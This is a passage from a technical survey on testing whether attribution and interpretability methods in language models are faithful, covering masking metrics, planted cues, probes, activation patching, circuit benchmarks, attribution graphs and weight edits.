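Comparing attribution scores with the words people consider important is a poor way to test whether the scores are correct. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues, includes questions about medical trials for which doctors marked the relevant evidence. One method scored words by attention, the weights that set how much information a network takes from each position. Its top words matched the doctors' marks far better than a gradient method's did. But removing the attention method's top words left the classifier's output almost unchanged, while removing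 the gradient method's changed it slightly. The classifier was poor at this task, so the example proves little about either method, but it shows that scores can match human marks without identifying the words the model relies on.

Researchers therefore use two other tests. They remove the top-scored words and measure how the output changes, or they plant a cue in the training data so that they know in advance which words should score highest.

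### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $x$ be a text, $r$ the words with the highest attribution scores, and $m$ the probability of the label that the model chose for the full text. *ERASER* defines

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the top words and $r$ is those words alone. If the method found the words that mattered, removing them should lower the probability a lot and keeping only them should lower it very little. A good method therefore has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

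Suppose a classifier assigns a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.60 without the two words that have the highest attribution scores, and 0.90 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. As a null baseline, two words chosen at random might give a probability of 0.93 when removed and 0.55 when kept alone, for scores of 0.02 and 0.40.

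The result also depends on how many words the researcher removes, so the benchmark averages the results for the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. On its film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random scores.

Models A and B from the previous section show why researchers report both measures. Let $r$ be only one of the two cues. In model A, where either cue is enough, $r$ is sufficient but not necessary. The output stays at 1 whether we remove $r$ or keep only $r$, so both measures are 0. In model B, which needs both cues, both measures are 1 because $r$ is necessary but not sufficient. The two cues matter equally in each model, so no ranking could have done better with a single word. A poor result can therefore come from how the model combines its cues rather than from a fault in the attribution method.

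### Text unlike the training data

Cutting a review down to two words produces text unlike the classifier's training data. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that a fall in performance on such text could come from either the missing information or the strangeness of the input. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal reply that, for a particular trained model, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output. They object instead that the size of the change depends on chance factors in training.

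They imagine a classifier trained on single words with positive or negative labels. A researcher measures the importance of a word by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The training data contained no masks, so the output for a mask depends largely on the classifier's random initial weights. If "great" gets 0.95 and the mask happens to get 0.50, comprehensiveness is 0.45. A second classifier, trained on the same words from different initial weights, might give the mask 0.90. Comprehensiveness would then be 0.05, even though both classifiers had learned the same thing about "great". Each output does rely on the word relative to a mask, but few people want to know about that contrast.

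High comprehensiveness can come entirely from how a model treats text with missing words, and a developer could exploit this. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an algorithm that detects whether words are missing from an input and adjusts the output if they are, without changing predictions for complete texts. On the medical-trial data, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention scores from 0.13 to 0.61 and of random scores from 0.05 to 0.65.

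Shilpika and colleagues note that masking a word can give different results from replacing it with another, so they advise comparing attribution methods only under identical perturbations.

### Removing the same amount of information

Some tests avoid all-or-nothing cuts by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a word with a score of 0.9 is kept 90% of the time. Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with generally high scores then keeps more of the text.

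The effect was large for Llama 3.1 8B on film reviews. Random scores kept an expected 80 words, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. Because the random scores left the model more text to work with, they beat every established method in the comparison on this version of sufficiency, where higher is better.

Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise all of a method's scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ to the same power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

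$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

For example, scores of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09 average 0.33. Taking square roots ($\alpha = 0.5$) turns them into 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.5. The words' ranking stays the same, and any other method adjusted to $\pi = 0.5$ will also keep half of the words on average. The researchers repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results into one number.

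With this correction, random scores had the worst average sufficiency for both Llama and a second model, Mistral 7B, as they should. But for each model, random scores had better average comprehensiveness than at least two of the real methods.

Grad-ELLM, a method the paper introduces, had the best average comprehensiveness for both models. For one model, however, this depended on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the values were much larger than on the other four datasets. On those four, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.55, slightly below the 0.57 of two older methods.

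Most methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above one half. Huang and Chan could not tell whether the models needed more context to do the task at all or whether the methods had ranked the top words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that text with randomly blanked words may still be unlike natural text, so equalising the amount solves only one of the two problems.

### Answers from memory

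A large language model may give the same answer after a researcher masks the relevant words because it learned the answer during training. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that this makes masking tests unreliable for these models, which may still predict a sentiment when no sentiment words remain. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that comprehensiveness was limited for all the methods it compared on biographies, and attributes this to the fact that the models can write plausible text from memory.

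Suppose a prompt contains a passage stating that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then asks where the tower is. An attribution method gives the highest score to "Paris" in the passage, but masking that word doesn't change the answer. The method may be wrong, and the model never used the passage. Or the model may have used the passage when it was intact and relied on what it learned in training when the word was masked. The second case is like model A, with one of the two redundant cues stored in the weights.

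To tell these apart, a researcher can make the passage conflict with what the model remembers. If the passage puts the tower in Rome and the model answers "Rome", memory alone cannot explain the answer, and masking "Rome" should change it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses conflicting contexts to compute both measures, using log-probabilities instead of probabilities. But a model may treat a passage that contradicts its memory differently from one that agrees with it, so the result may not apply to ordinary prompts.

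Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that masked text can also trigger a refusal. The probability of the original answer then falls sharply, and comprehensiveness rises, for reasons that may be unrelated to the masked words.

### Training the model on masked text

If masked text is a problem because the model was not trained on any, developers can add it to the training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens replaced, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. They then compared attribution methods with a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the measure. Given equal computing time, established methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, did not consistently beat the random search. The only method that did was a more systematic search that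 the researchers designed.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, trained classifiers on batches in which half of the texts had between 0% and 100% of their tokens masked. They used a statistical test to check that texts with the top-scored words masked still resembled the classifier's training data. They recomputed the scores after each round of masking, which helps with redundant cues because model A, for example, depends entirely on "a masterpiece" once "9/10" is masked in the review.

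On 16 datasets, attribution methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient methods. Part of that advantage comes from the faithfulness test itself, which also masks words.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from classifiers to language model pretraining. Their company, Guide Labs, trained the eight-billion-parameter Steerling-8B to reconstruct texts with randomly masked tokens, so that the model learns to treat a mask as a position with no information available. They consider attribution scores faithful only if the scores meet two conditions.

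*Agreement* means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention. The error $|\Delta\ell - \hat{\Delta}\ell|$ must not exceed a stated tolerance, where $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the output's logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change that the scores imply. *Validity* means that the model's training included that kind of intervention. Suppose the scores imply that masking a word will lower the logit by 2.0, and it falls by 1.8. With a tolerance of 0.3, the scores satisfy agreement, but they fail on validity if the model was not trained on masked inputs.

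According to the paper, gradient methods tend to fail on agreement, while methods such as SHAP and occlusion fail on validity when used on models that were not trained on masked text.

These conditions are clearer than a general demand for faithfulness, but whether scores meet them still depends on which interventions researchers choose. In model A, occlusion's scores meet the agreement condition if researchers mask one cue at a time, but not if they mask both. Training on masks also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory, and could even encourage it by rewarding the model for filling in whatever is missing.

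The remedy also applies only to models trained with masking. Masked training may change which words a model relies on, so a team can't explain an existing model by training a masked version and assuming that the results carry over. In an evaluation of its own product, Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

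### Planting a cue

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require cutting the text. They took ordinary datasets, including film reviews, and added copies of some texts with invented tokens inserted at random positions. The tokens alone determined the label of each copy. In the simplest version, #0 meant the first label and #1 the second. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

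The researchers trained one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data, then tested both on new texts that all contained a planted cue. The first classifier got at least 99.7% right, while the second got 50% because the labels were unrelated to the surrounding text. These results show that the first classifier used the planted tokens. It also did almost as well as the second on unmodified texts, so it had still learned the real task.

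They applied the attribution methods only after these checks. They measured precision, the share of the highest-ranked tokens that belonged to the cue. For a one-token cue they looked at the top token, and for a two-token cue the top two. If a method ranks one of two cue tokens first and the other tenth, its precision is 50%.

Two other planted cues were more complex than the single token. In one, #0 or #1 indicated the label only if another special token was also present. In the other, #0 and #1 both appeared, and their order determined the label. These cues are closer to ratings such as "4/10", where neither number means much by itself.

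The table gives precision on film reviews, in per cent, for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time.

| Method and setting | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 99 | 87 | 96 | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 41 | 38 | 41 | 25 | 27 | 20 |
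| Gradient times input | 59 | 35 | 50 | 100 | 35 | 81 |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | 59 | 35 | 50 | 99 | 67 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 99 | 62 | 61 | 100 | 71 | 79 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 99 | 77 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 80 |

The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. Gradient methods produce a vector for each token, which researchers have to reduce to one score. Using the vector's length as the score found nearly all the planted tokens in BERT, while using the average of its values missed most of them, presumably because positive and negative values cancelled out. With integrated gradients, changing the reference from zero to the mask token raised BERT's precision on single tokens from 59% to 99%, but increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

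LIME usually worked better when it replaced words with an "unknown word" token than with a mask. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the data used to train BERT on the task contained unknown words but no masks. The unnatural inputs that distort comprehensiveness can therefore also distort the attribution scores.

All these figures come from single training runs on small and now old models, so the table doesn't show which method is best for a current language model. But it gives good reason to distrust any general claim that a method is faithful, because the gradient's length was the best choice for BERT and one of the worst for two-token cues in the LSTM.

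### Actor names as a weaker cue

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews, a more realistic and less extreme cue than an invented token that always determines the label. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify short extracts from reviews. One "good" actor appeared only in positive reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. Only 72 of nearly 25,000 training reviews, about 0.3%, contained a planted name.

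This was enough to mislead the model. It classified 84.1% of positive reviews correctly with their original names, but only 54.3% when the researchers inserted the bad actor's name. Inserting the good actor's name into negative reviews lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 33.4%. Unlike the invented tokens, the names did not always determine the prediction, because the rest of the review also influenced it.

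Eshuijs and colleagues could also adjust the strength of the cue. When 1% of training reviews contained a planted name, the model misclassified every review with a misleading actor. When each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews and matched its usual label in 80% of those, misleading actors lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that responded to the names, concentrating on *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that select positions in the text and copy information from them. Using a form of activation patching, they compared reviews containing the bad actor's name with the same reviews containing a neutral name. One head in layer 11 had the largest effect on the label, and two heads in layer 10 had smaller effects. These heads copied information that earlier layers had computed at the position of the name.

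Copying the activations along this route from a run with the bad actor into a run with a neutral name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by 11.0 points. Inserting the bad actor's name itself lowered it by 19.5 points, so the route accounted for more than half of the effect.

Eshuijs and colleagues turned this finding into an attribution method. For each important head, the method multiplies the attention given to a token by the evidence for a label that the head would copy from that token, then adds up the results. In their test on 1,000 positive reviews, the new method and LIME ranked the bad actor above neutral names about equally well, and both did better than integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, and it needed one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers designed it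 after studying how GPT-2 handled this same cue.

They got more direct evidence by disabling the heads. The average accuracy loss caused by misleading actor names fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point. The heads that supplied the attribution scores therefore carried most of the cue's influence.

### From planted cues to unplanted ones

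An attribution method that finds one kind of planted cue may miss another. In the LSTM, gradient times input found all the single-token cues in film reviews but only 35% of the tokens when the cue depended on context. Madsen and colleagues conclude that results from planted cues can't be generalised to the models and datasets people care about, because faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless recommend the test, because researchers can use it to learn what a model relied on, which they can't learn from human highlights.

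These positions are compatible if researchers use the test to choose a method for a particular task. A team that suspects its classifier relies on company names could add a few invented companies to a copy of the training data, retrain the classifier, and see which attribution method detects them. The result is more informative when the planted cue, model and data closely resemble the real case. Retraining a large language model may cost too much, and testing a smaller one instead would give weaker evidence about the large model.

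Many real cues are also harder to highlight than a name. A model may rely on the number of words two sentences share, or on a grammatical pattern, as the OLMo-2 models did in Shaib and colleagues' experiments. Even accurate word scores might not reveal such a cue to a reader. Eshuijs and colleagues note a related weakness in their own method. A model that combines information from a whole sentence may store the result at the final full stop, which the method would then highlight.

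In one encouraging case from their study, the head-based method was better than LIME and integrated gradients at finding a naturally occurring rating, "4/10", in reviews without planted actors. The researchers could count this as a success only because earlier work, including Ross and colleagues' edits, had shown that classifiers rely on such ratings.

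## Intervening on the model's internal computation

Editing a prompt can show that an answer depends on a word, but not how the model gets from the word to the answer. Researchers who run a model themselves can study this intermediate computation directly, because they can read and overwrite any activation. Eshuijs and colleagues, for example, disabled the attention heads that carried the influence of actors' names. The same methods work for facts and skills that a model learned without anyone planting them.

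### Reading activations with a probe

A probe trained on one layer's activations may accurately predict which city a landmark is in even if the model has not computed the city by that layer, because the probe could have learned to match landmarks to cities itself. The activation at "Eiffel Tower" almost certainly identifies the landmark, and a large enough probe can memorise which city each landmark is in.

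John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, called a *control task*. A control task for landmarks would assign each one a random city, so that the Eiffel Tower is always in Lima and the Colosseum always in Oslo. The researcher trains a second probe of the same design on these labels and tests it on new prompts about the same landmarks. The labels are arbitrary, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. The real probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy minus the second probe's accuracy.

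Suppose a large probe gets 97% of the real cities right and 93% of the random ones. Its selectivity is only four points, so memorisation could explain most of its success. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 60% gives better evidence that the activations encode location in an accessible form. Hewitt and Liang, who worked with grammatical categories, found that simple linear probes tended to be more selective than larger ones.

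Even a perfectly selective probe provides only associational evidence, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. To find out whether the model uses the information it decodes, the researcher has to change the activation and let the rest of the computation run.

### Ablation and patching on one pair of prompts

Suppose a researcher runs the model on the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", saves all the activations, and computes $m = z_{\text{Paris}} - z_{\text{Rome}}$ for each prompt, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The difference is 4 on the Eiffel prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt.

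In an *ablation*, the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head in layer 5, with zero or with its average over many other prompts, and reruns the Eiffel prompt. If $m$ falls from 4 to 1, the head was necessary for most of the model's preference for "Paris". If $m$ stays at 4, the model can prefer "Paris" just as strongly without the head.

*Activation patching* can test sufficiency. The researcher copies the head's activation from the Eiffel run into the Colosseum run. If $m$ rises from −4 to 2, the patch has closed six points of the eight-point gap between the two runs, and this one activation is enough to make the model prefer "Paris" in a sentence about the Colosseum. Copying from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run tests necessity again, because it removes the head's information about the Eiffel Tower.

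A component can pass one test and fail the other, as the cues in models A and B did. One of two redundant heads may be sufficient but not necessary, and one of two heads that must work together may be necessary but not sufficient.

The choice of the second prompt also matters because, as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, it largely defines the task under study. Both of our prompts call for the name of a city, so a head that recognises this behaves the same way in both runs, and patching it has no effect. The model may still need that head to answer, which an ablation with zeros could reveal.

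Researchers apply the same tests to a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that they propose as the explanation for a behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ablate everything outside a circuit $C$ to see whether it is sufficient, and compute

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every component ablated. This ratio is called the circuit's faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than before. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit itself and keep the rest. A perfect circuit scores 1 on the first test, and the remainder of the model scores 0 on the second.

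### Estimating many patches at once

Testing every connection separately takes at least one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

Here $a$ is a component's activation on the prompt under study, $a'$ is its activation on the other prompt, and the gradient is the rate at which $m$ changes with $a$. If the patch would raise an activation by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated change in $m$ is 1. One run of each prompt and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching each component.

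This is a first-order estimate, so it has the same weakness on curved functions as gradient times input. Mueller and colleagues got better results by averaging the gradient over five points between the two prompts, similar to integrated gradients.

Arora and colleagues used a different remedy, which needs only one backward pass. They held some quantities, such as the attention weights, at their values for the current prompt while computing the gradients. This makes the network behave linearly around that prompt. They used the altered network only to score components, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model. These circuits were better than those from integrated gradients with ten backward passes in almost all their settings.

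### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable.

In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by importance. The researchers use the ranking to build circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plot each circuit's faithfulness against its size. The *circuit performance ratio* is the area under this curve, so a method scores higher when it gives high ranks to components that help the model give the right answer. The *circuit-model distance* is the area between the curve and 1. It is zero when circuits of every size favor the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does, so it is the better measure for explaining the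 model's behavior.

The table gives distances for one task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The last column comes from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit for this task. This column gives the AUROC, which is how often a connection in that circuit scored higher than one outside it. Random scores would give about 0.5.

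| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

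Averaging gradients between inputs gave the best results overall on both measures. But plain attribution patching recovered the known circuit slightly better, so a method that scores well on ordinary models may not have found the right connections.

Exact patching performed surprisingly poorly, given that it measures what the other methods estimate. This may be partly because it was too slow to run on many examples. Mueller and colleagues also point out that it tests each connection alone, whereas building a circuit means ablating many connections at once, and their separate effects may not predict their combined effect.

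In the other track, researchers start with a hypothesis about the steps a model takes. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might store a carry of 1 before computing the tens digit. If so, replacing the stored carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the hypothesis predicts.

The main difficulty is finding which part of an activation holds the variable. A simple approach selects some of the individual numbers in the activation, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* first rewrites the activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. *Distributed alignment search* learns directions in the activation by training on the swaps themselves.

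Distributed alignment search had the best results overall. When the variable was a city's continent, country or language, its swaps worked in 58–75% of cases in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers. Swapping selected neurons worked in 53–68% of cases, and swapping selected autoencoder features in 50–64%. The autoencoder features did no better than neurons on the other tasks either.

Sparse autoencoders are trained without reference to the variable a researcher will look for, so distributed alignment search has a clear advantage over them. That advantage does not explain why the autoencoders did no better than neurons, since the researchers selected autoencoder features and neurons in the same way. The result covers publicly available autoencoders and variables chosen beforehand, and autoencoders might still help researchers discover variables nobody had thought of.

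No method convincingly found the carry. The results for Gemma 2 were no better than chance, and the best layer of Llama 3.1 reached 65%. The models may add numbers without a carry, or they may store the carry in a form these methods cannot isolate.

Arora and colleagues add a reason not to dismiss neurons. Earlier work had built circuits from the output vector of the part of each layer that processes each position separately. They used the neurons inside that part instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With the improved gradient method, about 200 neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B chose a singular or plural verb, and the circuits were as small as those built from autoencoder features. The sentences came from four simple templates, so less regular behaviour may need larger circuits.

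### What the shared task added

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. Four teams submitted ten methods. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods, which raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John from 1.85 to 2.43. A ratio above 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, presumably because it leaves out components that work against that answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding components that support the right answer, but it is not an accurate copy of the model.

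Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign when it resampled the training examples. Its circuits often matched the full model very closely, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 their distance from it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the benchmark's leading method. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was clearly best for circuits and that the best method depends on the measure.

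In the variable track, one team added non-linear functions to distributed alignment search. Swapping a city's continent, country or language in Llama 3.1 then worked in 70–84% of cases. Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. Control tasks address this problem in probes, and a similar check would help here, such as testing how well the method can locate an invented variable.

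### Attribution graphs and their substitute model

Researchers at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs* in 2025 to trace the steps from a prompt to an answer. They build a substitute for the model by replacing the part of each layer that processes each position separately with a *transcoder*, a network trained to produce the same output using a small number of active features. They also fix the attention weights at their values for the prompt. The features then influence one another linearly, so the researchers can calculate how much each contributes to later features and to the answer.

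For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", such a graph can show a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". But the graph describes the substitute, which may reproduce the model's outputs without using the same steps. Researchers therefore check the graph against the original model by changing the highlighted features there.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran such checks on a large scale with Gemma 2 2B. The model's graph for the Dallas prompt contained 1,182 features, too many to interpret by hand. They observed the features on a few related prompts and grouped them by the words they responded to. One feature seemed to respond to the word "is" in the original prompt, but the related prompts showed that it was active on whatever word came just before "capital". They labelled it as a feature that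 promotes the output "capital".

They then tried to redirect the model's answers for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. They suppressed the features labelled with the first state, its capital or a city in it, and amplified the corresponding features of the second. The model named the second state's capital in 72.8% of pairs. The same intervention succeeded in 0.7% of pairs with random features matched for number and layer, and in 4.2% with the features that had the most influence in the graph.

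The labels contained useful information about the original model that influence scores alone did not provide. But one fixed intervention would work less than 72.8% of the time, because Birardi and Paulo counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of feature groups worked, and searched for a better strength when the default failed. The controls also had a search over strengths, so the search cannot easily explain why their success rate was so much lower. The method was less successful on some other subjects, redirecting only 18.9% of answers about painters.

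### Checking SHAP scores by steering features

Attribution methods can score internal features as well as words. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared such scores with the measured effects of changing features in GPT-2 Small. They trained probes to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from sparse-autoencoder features in layer 7, and scored 116 of these features with SHAP and other methods. They then increased each feature's activation in GPT-2 itself, which is called *steering*, and recorded the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

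For a non-linear probe, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. SHAP's correlation with the size of the steering effects was only 0.28, and its scores did not predict whether a feature would make the output more positive or negative. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them identifies the features that matter.

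The researchers also edited sentences so that they would know which features had changed. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment, SHAP distinguished the changed features from random ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, although GPT-2's logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of these cases. The researchers suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too slight to detect.

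The failure may be only partly due to SHAP, because SHAP explained the probe, while steering changed GPT-2. If the probe relied on information that GPT-2 doesn't use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", SHAP could explain the probe correctly and still fail the steering test. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task.

### Removing directions from the weights

An edit to the weights can affect every prompt, so researchers can use it to compare what different abilities depend on. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from reciting its training data. They looked for directions in the weights that matter for a few texts but not for most.

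To find them, they estimated *curvature*, which is how sharply a model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Directions that many texts use have high curvature on average. A direction used for one memorised passage may matter greatly for that passage but hardly affects the average.

For a weight matrix $W$, they computed directions $v_j$ from the activations that enter it and $u_i$ from the gradients on its output side, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. This lets them write the matrix as

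$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ estimates the curvature of each piece. They kept the pieces with the largest products, enough to make up 60% of the total, and set the other $C_{ij}$ to zero. They did this in three of the later layers and compared the edited model with the original.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
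|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so it did some general damage. General damage alone would not explain why logical reasoning survived and recitation almost disappeared. On factual questions, the edit hurt the model much more when it had to recall the answer than when it could read it.

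The evidence doesn't establish that the model does arithmetic by recalling memorised sums. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. It could still plan the solution but failed at the addition, either because it had lost a memorised sum or because the edit had damaged a precise mechanism that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge they can only speculate about why some tasks are more fragile.

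Removing the directions also affected some facts more than others. The model's accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed little, while its accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original. Some knowledge from training therefore lies outside the removed directions. The researchers do not claim to have erased the memorised texts, which may reappear after further training.

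### How interventions mislead

Ablating a component sometimes has no effect because another component compensates. Wang and colleagues found such compensation in GPT-2 Small in 2023, using the sentences about Mary and John. When they disabled the heads that copied the right name into the output, other heads that had contributed little did part of the copying instead. These backup heads are harder to find than ordinary redundant components because they may do almost nothing until the main heads are disabled. As with other redundant causes, researchers have to ablate the main and backup heads together.

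An intervention can also create activations that the model never produces by itself. Arora and colleagues note that setting a component to zero may do this. The output may then change because later layers receive abnormal input. Patching from another prompt avoids impossible values for a single component, but a run that combines parts of an Eiffel prompt with parts of a Colosseum prompt may still be abnormal as a whole. Birardi and Paulo amplified features by a factor of 20 by default, which is far from normal operation. Their random controls show that such a disturbance rarely produces the intended capital by accident, but they do not show that the model normally finds capitals this way.

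Some errors come from the measurements around an intervention. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six such errors from one research programme on how models decide to refuse requests. The evidence for each comes from only one or two of four models, so it is unclear how common these errors are.

A patch in Llama 3.1 8B seemed to raise the tendency to refuse in some cases and lower it in others. One problem was a ceiling effect, as the model already refused 83–100% of these requests and had little room to refuse more. The same patch had a consistent effect on another output, so it was working.

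A ceiling can also create a false asymmetry. In GPT-OSS-20B, inserting reasoning of one kind reversed 7 of 7 decisions, while inserting the opposite kind reversed 0 of 7. The 0 of 7 came from cases that started at the ceiling, and with so few cases the true reversal rate could be as high as about 43%. A stronger version of the inserted text later reversed 6 of 10, which showed that the model could change its answer in both directions.

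Researchers can also intervene too late in the computation. A comparison at layer 16 suggested a large difference between Llama 3.1 and OLMo-3 in how easily their decisions could be reversed. In Llama, patches meant to undo a refusal worked at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, which suggests that the answer was largely settled by then. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the two models at layer 12, the difference shrank from about 1.0 to 0.3.

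A null baseline can fail as well. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a direction in the activations was related to a chosen set of directions by comparing its overlap with the set to the overlap for random directions that had the same spread as real activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single coordinate accounted for 59% of the variation in the activations, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. This raised the threshold for a significant overlap to 0.92 out of 1, which almost nothing could exceed. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread largely corrected the problem.

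At one position in OLMo-3, even directions known to be related to the set overlapped with it by only 0.40 to 0.47, below the random threshold of about 0.56. A low overlap at that position therefore would not have shown that some other direction was unrelated to the set.

The last example is an error in dividing credit among components. The contributions that Reblitz-Richardson calculated for the components of OLMo-3 should have added up to the change they jointly produced, but their sum was about three times too large. OLMo-3 rescales the output of each block before passing it on, and the calculation left out that step. The original check required only that the sum reach 90% of the true value, so a sum that was too large passed. Including the rescaling brought the sum to 99.99% of the true value.

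## Comparing models trained with and without particular data

Interventions on a finished model can identify the components an answer depends on, but not the training text it came from. Suppose a model accepts the phrase "a beautiful five days", which pairs the singular "a" with a plural noun. The model may have read thousands of similar phrases, or it may have extended what it learned from other parts of English. Testing the finished model on more phrases cannot distinguish these explanations, because the model could accept them either way.

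To test whether a model accepts a type of phrase because it saw examples in training, researchers can remove every such phrase from the training text, train a second model on the rest, and check whether it still accepts the phrase. Misra and Kim (2024), in *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models*, call this approach *controlled rearing* or *filtered-corpus training*. It applies the counterfactual definition of reliance to training data, so a behaviour relies on a set of examples if a model trained without them would behave differently. The second model is a new network with different weights, so the conclusion is about training on that corpus and not about the inner workings of one particular model.

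### Building the comparison

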